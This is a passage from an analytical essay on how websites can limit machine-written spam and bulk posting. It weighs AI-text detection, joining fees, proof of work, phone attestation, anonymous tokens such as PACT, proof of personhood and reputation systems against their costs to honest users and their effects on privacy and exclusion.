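Total submissions did not fall after the limit on each person took effect. The archive received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit on each person can't cap the total, because 21,000 people submitting two papers each would reach 42,000, and co-authors can take turns as the submitter. The October figure might have been higher without the limit, but one month is too short to tell. The limit does make it harder for one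 person to take up a large share of the moderators' time.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the archive has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare. Researchers who use AI tools and automated laboratories may now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi regards their work as human science because people still choose the questions. On this view, the limit holds back good papers by productive scientists as well as bad ones by careless authors. This is a strong objection, and a better way to review papers would resolve it. Until the archive has one, some papers must wait, and a limit on everyone at least doesn't require moderators to guess who used a machine.

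### Judging the writer and judging the contribution

Avasthi discloses at the start of the essay that Claude organised it from a list of grievances and ideas, and that Avasthi then argued with the draft and revised it. A ban on machine-written text would presumably exclude the essay, though a site that judges posts by what they add might well accept it.

Curl at first had rules about who or what wrote a report, but it has dropped them. All of the hundreds of reports it received in the months before November 2026 involved AI to some extent, so a ban would now exclude them all, including the one about the serious flaw. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* explains how outsiders can follow and challenge the team's verdicts on reports. Stenberg tells reporters that how they found a flaw rarely matters to the team. A good report opens with a few sentences in the reporter's own words, then gives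 a demonstration and a proposed fix. These requirements move some of the work back to the sender, and anyone who can't write the opening sentences probably hasn't understood the flaw.

Under *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question, so pasting in its answer without improving it adds nothing. LessWrong's guide is one minute for every 50 words, so an author who follows it spends at least five times as long on a post as someone who reads 250 words a minute. But moderators can't see how long an author spent, so they still have to judge from the result.

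Judging what a post adds is fairer, but it takes up the reader's time, which is scarce, so sites keep returning to the question of who wrote it. That question would take little effort to answer if software could reliably recognise machine-written text, but the recent evidence on detecting text is much less encouraging than Deezer's figures for music. A three-minute song contains millions of audio samples in which a generator can leave traces, whereas a comment may have fifty words, any of which a person might have typed.

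The detectors that Hao and colleagues ran on spam emails could estimate how much of a large collection was machine-written, but that estimate doesn't show who wrote a particular message. One of the two detectors in the study of Reddit's help-seeking communities was reliable for only one model.

Accusations are riskier still when few comments are machine-written. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026), a researcher of online communities, cites an estimate that about 5 per cent of the content on Reddit is AI-generated. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. At that 5 per cent rate, out of 1,000 comments it would flag 45 written by machines and 19 written by people, so about three accusations in ten would be false. A site could reasonably use such a detector to choose which comments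 to look at first, but not to ban anyone.

Gilbert also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where people ask questions about history and volunteers remove any answer that isn't thorough. Machine-written answers cause trouble there partly because they arrive so fast. Reddit promotes posts that collect votes early, so an answer that takes a minute to generate can rise while a historian is still writing a better one. Checking the quick answer also takes someone who knows the subject. Reddit's own review tool can apply a community's written rules, but a fluent answer with a subtle error may not break any rule that a program can check. Moderators who used to judge only the answers now also have to decide whether a person wrote them, with no more hours than before.

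Gilbert admits that the moderators have banned real people they took for bots and have wrongly accused people of using AI. Members also accuse one another in public, and the moderators delete all such accusations. The targets are seldom bots and are often people with real expertise, including a famous historian who had taken part for years. Gilbert writes that the accusations fall disproportionately on people who learned English as a second language, especially in former Commonwealth countries, and on people with disabilities. This is a moderator's account, not a measurement, but such errors would be likely wherever people treat formal or unusual prose as a sign of a machine.

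AskHistorians allows some uses of AI and lets people appeal, but Gilbert has still seen members withdraw after a false accusation. A falsely accused historian may not come back, whereas a spammer who loses an account can open another the same day.

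## Limiting volume without puzzles: payment, identity, devices and reputation

A site that can't tell who wrote a post can still limit how much each sender posts, as arXiv did with papers. Such a limit does little if opening another account costs only the few tenths of a cent that a CAPTCHA now adds. Mozilla (2026), which makes the Firefox browser, argues that a site needs to know only that each visitor stays under some rate, not who the visitor is, and that the rate limit has to depend on something an attacker can't easily get more of. That could be money, computing time, a phone, a proven identity or a good record.

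### Payment and deposits

A site can charge people to join. MetaFilter, a long-running discussion site, charges new members $5 once. Suppose, as before, that a published message earns a spammer a tenth of a cent and costs a hundredth of a cent to write. To recover the $5, the spammer has to publish more than 5,500 messages before the site closes the account. A fraudster whose messages earn $1 each recovers it after five. The fee also does little against somebody who pays with stolen cards.

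A refundable deposit costs honest members less, because they lose only the use of the money. A spammer loses the whole deposit at the first detection, but so does a member whom the reviewer flags by mistake. For the member in the earlier example, who had a 45 per cent chance of a wrong flag, a $5 deposit would cost about $2.26 on average. A site that keeps forfeited deposits also profits from its own errors, which is a good reason to give the money to somebody else.

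Dwork and Naor (1993), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, rejected ordinary fees for email. They didn't want a note between friends to cost as much as a stamp, and thought high charges would leave email underused. Very small automatic payments might avoid these problems. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for millions of sites, has opened a waiting list for a gateway that lets a site charge visitors for access to any page or dataset. Payment would be in stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency. A site could in principle charge for posting in the same way.

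Card payments usually reveal a name to the site or its payment company. They also exclude people without cards, and the same price is much harder for some people to pay than for others. Hired CAPTCHA solvers in 2010 earned less than 20 cents an hour, so $5 was more than 25 hours' pay.

### Proof of work

Dwork and Naor proposed in 1992 that senders spend computing time on each message instead of money. The sender's computer condenses the message m, the time t and the recipient's address d with a hash function h, which produces a short string that nobody can predict without running the function. It then spends the computing time calculating y = f(h(m·t·d)) and sends y with the message. The recipient's program checks y and discards the message if y is wrong or t is too far from the present.

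The function f has to be moderately hard to compute and easy to check, and computing a thousand answers has to take about a thousand times as much work as computing one. The simplest of Dwork and Naor's examples is a square root modulo a prime, which means finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a very large prime. If the prime is 1,024 bits long, finding the answer takes about a thousand multiplications and checking it takes one. The calculation includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't reuse an answer for the next recipient. Senders on a recipient's list of regular correspondents skip the calculation, and conference organisers and other wanted bulk mailers pay a trusted agent who knows a shortcut.

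*"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) estimates in two ways how long the calculation for each email should take. The first treats spammers as businesses that buy their own computers. Spammers then charged around 0.005 cents per email but had once charged 0.1 cents, which sellers of mortgages or fake medicines could still afford. At the higher price, a spammer would need to send 2,000 emails a day from each computer to earn $2 for its costs and a wage. To prevent that, each email has to take at least 43 seconds of computing. The average computer sent about 60 ordinary emails a day, which left honest senders a margin of 33 times. But the best puzzles still ran four times as fast on some machines as on others, which cut the margin to about 8 times.

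The second calculation assumed that spammers use other people's computers, as most already did. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1 per cent of email would mean limiting each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would have to take 346 seconds of computing. The average legitimate user's computer would then spend almost six hours a day on its 60 emails, at its owner's expense, while the spammer would pay nothing for the computing.

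Averages also hide the people who send a lot. Laurie and Clayton's slides show that 1.56 per cent of the computers at a large British internet provider sent more than 250 emails a day. Some were mailing lists that a scheme could exempt. Because people write their mail in bursts while a spammer's machine runs all night, 13 per cent of the computers exceeded the equivalent hourly rate. Others later tried to rescue the idea by combining it with the sender's reputation. jl.ly's *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage* (2006) repeated the objection to one such paper: "on a net full of zombies, proof of work doesn't work." (Zombies are hijacked computers.)

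The idea came back in the 2020s as a way to limit crawlers that collect text for AI companies, which can overwhelm a small site by requesting every page. Since 2025 many free software projects have protected their pages with Anubis, a free program that makes each visitor's browser search for a number whose hash begins with enough zeros, then lets that browser in for some days. An ordinary reader waits a moment once, but a crawler that keeps no record of having passed must repeat the work for each page.

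Even so, the cost is small. If the puzzle takes one second and a processor costs 2 cents an hour, a million pages cost a crawler less than $6. Such puzzles probably help mainly because crude crawlers don't run the code at all, but their operators can change that. The figures are worse for spam. A puzzle would have to occupy a processor for three minutes to cost a spammer as much as the cheapest CAPTCHA solution, and an old phone would take far longer to solve it.

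### Device checks

Most people already own a phone, and phones are expensive to buy in bulk. A site can check a phone's hardware and software through remote attestation. A protected part of the device, which its owner can't alter, signs a description of them, and the site or its contractor checks the signature.

Google launched a successor to reCAPTCHA in April 2026. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) explains that when a visit looks fraudulent, the site can involve a human by showing a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone. According to Google's support page, an iPhone needs iOS 15 or later, and an Android phone needs a recent version of Play Services, Google's background software.

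Zhen writes that Google designed the check to make automated fraud "economically unviable". Whether it does depends on how many checks one phone can pass. Suppose an attacker buys phones for $50 each and uses them for a year. If a phone passes one check a minute, each pass costs about a hundredth of a cent, a tenth of what the cheapest CAPTCHA solvers charge. If Google allowed ten a day, each would cost about 1.4 cents. The attacker might not need to buy phones. Unless the system checks that the phone is near the screen, a program can send a picture of the code to a hired worker, who scans it with their own phone.

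Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) points out that Android phones without Google's software fail the check by default. Doctorow's *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (2026), written for the digital rights group EFF, argues that this punishes people who choose independent versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS and CalyxOS, to escape Google's data collection. It compares the check to Web Environment Integrity, a plan that Google dropped in 2023 after a public outcry. That plan would have let sites detect what software a visitor's computer was running and refuse anyone with an ad blocker. People with photosensitive epilepsy or poor sight could also have lost the add-ons that make pages safe or legible for them.

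The new check is narrower than that plan, and Google still offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it. But an attacker's program can choose the puzzles too. A site that wants the phone check to stop machines will eventually have to remove the puzzles, and Doctorow's objection will then apply in full.

### Anonymous tokens

Apple has offered a more private kind of device check since 2022. An Apple device receives a limited batch of single-use tokens and hands one to a site, which learns that the device is genuine but not whose it is. Apple built this on Privacy Pass, a protocol that began in 2018 as a way to spare users of the anonymity network Tor repeated CAPTCHAs. The browser generates a random number and disguises it. After checking something about the visitor, the issuer signs the disguised number. The browser then removes the disguise, and the signature remains valid.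 When a site later receives the number, not even the issuer can tell which visitor it came from. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) says the company's network now handles billions of these tokens a day, mostly for services that hide users' network addresses.

The protocol has two weaknesses as a way of limiting volume. If a visitor misbehaves after using two of 100 tokens, the site can't cancel the other 98. And if many organisations issue tokens, the issuer's name reveals something about the visitor, such as a subscription to a particular newspaper.

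On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, a proposed standard that it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and the online shopping company Shopify. Mozilla describes a design that still needs security analysis. For a visitor to a forum, it would work like this:

1. The visitor already has a subscription, a verified phone number or an account in good standing somewhere. That organisation, the Anchor, gives the visitor's browser a few tokens called Endorsements.
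2. The forum chooses one Moderator, which will often be the forum itself, and the Moderator decides which Anchors to trust. On the first visit, the browser spends an Endorsement and proves that it came from one of those Anchors without revealing which.
3. The Moderator gives the browser a Credential containing a hidden counter, which represents how much the visitor may do.
4. At each later use, the Moderator checks only that the counter is high enough, then raises or lowers it according to the visitor's behaviour. It never sees the total and can't link one use to the next. To ban the visitor, it declines to return an updated Credential.

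*ACT* (2026), a draft for the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, describes one way to build such a counter. The browser chooses a secret serial number for each credential, and the issuer signs the credential without seeing the number. Spending credit reveals the number, so the holder can't spend the same credit twice.

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* uses the example of a VPN, which routes many subscribers' traffic through shared addresses. Sites often block these addresses because abusers use them too. If the VPN company vouched for each subscriber, a site could limit abusers individually and admit everyone else.

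A bulk sender would use whichever trusted Anchor has the easiest requirements to meet. The Moderator can't see which Anchor vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance, and Mozilla concedes that in practice the weakest Anchor determines its size. Suppose a trusted Anchor vouches for any free email account, accounts cost 0.8 cents each, as Gmail accounts once did, and each comes with ten Endorsements. A Credential then costs 0.08 cents, less than a CAPTCHA solution. Mozilla proposes that the Moderator calculate a score for each Anchor from encrypted reports, without learning which Anchor vouched for which visitor. The Moderator could then drop an Anchor whose users send a lot of spam, but only after the spam has arrived, and that Anchor's honest users would lose their Endorsements too.

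A critic at rud.is (2026), whose security research involves scanning the internet, accepts most of the cryptography but expects people to collect the tokens in bulk and sell them. Anchors could limit how many tokens each client receives, but they would need something stable to count against. The obvious candidate is the phone's hardware, which would make PACT another device check. The critic also objects that nobody has settled who may act as an Anchor. An email by Trouton (2025) shows that members of a web standards group were discussing the proposal by December 2025, but the June announcement gave no launch date.

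### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood limits each person rather than each email account, because one person can easily buy a hundred accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a trusted issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one credential. The holder can then show any site that they are a real person, under a pseudonym that differs from site to site. The issuer can't follow the holder's activity, and sites can't link the holder's pseudonyms, even if they compare records. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to break modern cryptography or turn up in person.

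A design study with the same main title, *Personhood Credentials* (2025), mentions iris patterns as one way to establish that a person hasn't enrolled before. World, a project that began as Worldcoin in 2023, scans irises for this purpose with a device called the Orb. Kenya suspended the project in its first weeks, and in 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans. World's co-founder Sam Altman also runs OpenAI, where Adler and some of the paper's other contributors worked.

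An attacker who wants 1,000 accounts on one site has to obtain 1,000 people's credentials. Some people will rent theirs out, and the price will be low where wages are low. At $5 each, the attacker would pay as much as with a $5 joining fee, but the money would go to the people renting out their credentials. The main benefit is that bans last, because each person always has the same pseudonym on a given site, so a spammer who loses an account can't open another with the same credential.

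When each person can have only one credential, a site that bans someone by mistake and refuses to review the ban shuts them out for life. Large sites close thousands of accounts a day by mistake, as Facebook's European figures showed. Personhood checks therefore need better appeals than sites offer now, or bans that expire. Some people may never get a credential at all because they lack identity papers, refuse a scan, or have a government that won't issue one.

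### Reputation

A site can also let anyone in and limit what newcomers can do. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, a new member can answer straight away but needs 50 points to comment on other people's posts. One approving vote on an answer earns 10 points. The Python forum that had trouble with Akismet had a person review new users' first topics.

Limiting reach lowers what a message earns, whereas the other measures in this section raise the cost of an account. If a site shows a newcomer's posts to only one reader in twenty until established members approve of them, a message that would otherwise earn a tenth of a cent earns about 0.005 cents. That is half the assumed cost of writing it with a model, so spam loses money even if accounts are free and the reviewer misses everything. If writing becomes ten times cheaper, spam becomes profitable again, and the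 site has to cut reach further or add another cost.

Spammers can also build a reputation by posting dozens of harmless comments for a fraction of a cent and voting for them from a second account. Votes from accounts with little standing should therefore count for less. The discussion site Lobsters admits people only by invitation from a member and keeps a public record of who invited whom. When a spammer gets in, moderators can look at the inviter and everyone else that person invited. This doesn't require real names, but it excludes people who know nobody on the site. A false accusation does more harm to an established member, who loses years of standing.

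Members have to read newcomers' posts before those posts can rise. If the hypothetical forum shows each one to 20 members, 1,000 newcomer posts a day would take up 20,000 readings, two-thirds of the 30,000 that its 500 readers can do each day. Limiting reach protects readers from any single spammer, but a large number of newcomers still leaves fewer readings for the honest ones.

### Visitors that act for people

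All this assumes that a site wants people and not programs, which is becoming less reliable as a way to decide whom to admit. Cloudflare gives the example of an assistant that books concert tickets its owner would otherwise have booked by hand, and concludes that sites have both wanted bots and unwanted humans. If a ticket tout hired fifty people to buy seats, for example, they would all pass a test that only checked whether they were human.

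The number of such assistants is disputed. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026) reports an estimate by Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, that bots make up about 56 per cent of internet traffic. rud.is relays an objection that a similar figure counted only requests for web pages, and that people still made about two-thirds of all requests on Cloudflare's own chart. Search crawlers were the largest group of bots, and agents acting for users were the smallest that Cloudflare classified. In mid-2026, these agents were more a reason to design the next system differently than a present burden.

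Companies that run crawlers can identify themselves. OpenAI, Google and Amazon sign requests from their platforms with a cryptographic key, so a site can check where a request came from and block or limit that operator. An assistant working for one person shouldn't have to reveal whose it is. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for such cases, lets a site limit each bot's requests and serve bots different content. A site can't use it to keep a list of banned bots or audit what one bot did, because both require identifying the bot.

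Under PACT, an agent can carry its owner's Credential, so its requests use up the owner's allowance and its misbehaviour lowers the owner's counter. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent can act as an Anchor, and sites can decide whether to trust that company. Google's new system lets a site write its own rules for different kinds of agent, but its QR code still stops an agent until a person scans the code with a phone.

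Limiting posts per person solves most of a forum's volume problem. If each of its 1,000 members may post five times a day, the forum receives at most 5,000 posts a day, whether people or their agents write them. That is still five times what members posted before they had agents, so the forum would need to lower its limit.

### The privacy objection and the reply

Cloudflare itself makes the case against building systems that let browsers prove facts anonymously. Once browsers can prove one fact this way, sites can ask for others. A token that shows its holder has solved a puzzle could later show that the holder owns an approved device or has an Apple or Google account, and anyone without the required device or account would be shut out.

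rud.is describes how that could happen without anyone intending it. At first a token only lets its holder skip a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry one, a visitor without a token looks more suspicious, and each site reasonably adds a little more friction for those who have none. In the end the token is compulsory in practice, although no site or standard ever required it. The people left outside would include users of Tor and unusual browsers, the operators of web archives, and security researchers whose scanners will never have an account anywhere.

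Cloudflare replies that sites are already restricting access by demanding logins and email addresses, blocking shared connections, and identifying browsers by their technical quirks (fingerprinting). A browser can tell its user when a site asks for a proof, and can refuse, but silent fingerprinting is harder to refuse. Cloudflare expects that without a private alternative, more sites will require an account before showing anything.

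The reply is convincing about tracking, since a site that learns only that a visitor is under a limit learns far less than one that demands an email address. Cloudflare acknowledges, though, that network addresses, cookies and timing can still link visits that the cryptography keeps apart. The reply is weaker on exclusion, because a system that tracks nobody still keeps people out. Mozilla answers that visitors without tokens would get a CAPTCHA or a login page, as they do now. The critic wants a firmer promise that sites will never penalise these visitors. No site could keep that promise and still use tokens to limit spam, because spammers would arrive without them. A site could, however, limit visitors without tokens to a few posts a day and have a person check their first posts.

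Cloudflare proposes judging any such system by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device, browser and operating system and still use the web. Device checks fail this test once sites stop offering alternatives. Proof of work, invitations and deposits pass, though each excludes some people in its own way. PACT would pass only if sites trusted many independent Anchors, and Cloudflare admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to achieve that.

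The costs in the table are rough and follow the examples above.

| Option | Cost to honest users | Cost to bulk senders | Privacy | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining fee | $5 once | $5 per account, unless the card is stolen | Payment company usually learns a name | People without cards, and those for whom $5 is a lot |
| Deposit | Use of the money, and all of it after a wrongful ban | $5 per closed account | As for a fee | As for a fee |
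| Proof of work | Seconds to minutes of computing | About 0.0006 cents per second, or nothing on hijacked machines | Reveals nothing about the sender | People with old devices or scripts switched off |
| Device check | Owning and scanning with an approved phone | From 0.01 to over 1 cent per pass, depending on the limit per phone | Site learns that the device is approved | People with independent software or no smartphone |
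| Anonymous tokens (PACT) | Almost nothing for those with a suitable account | Price of the easiest trusted account, shared among its tokens | Site learns only whether the visitor is under the limit | People and programs that no Anchor vouches for, if sites tighten the fallback |
| Proof of personhood | One enrolment, possibly with a body scan | Rent for one real person's credential per account | Issuer knows who enrolled, and sites see unrelated pseudonyms | People without papers, those who refuse the scan and those whom a site wrongly bans |
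| Reputation limits | Few readers or privileges at first | Time and harmless posts, or the price of an established account | Site keeps a history but needs no name | Newcomers without contacts |
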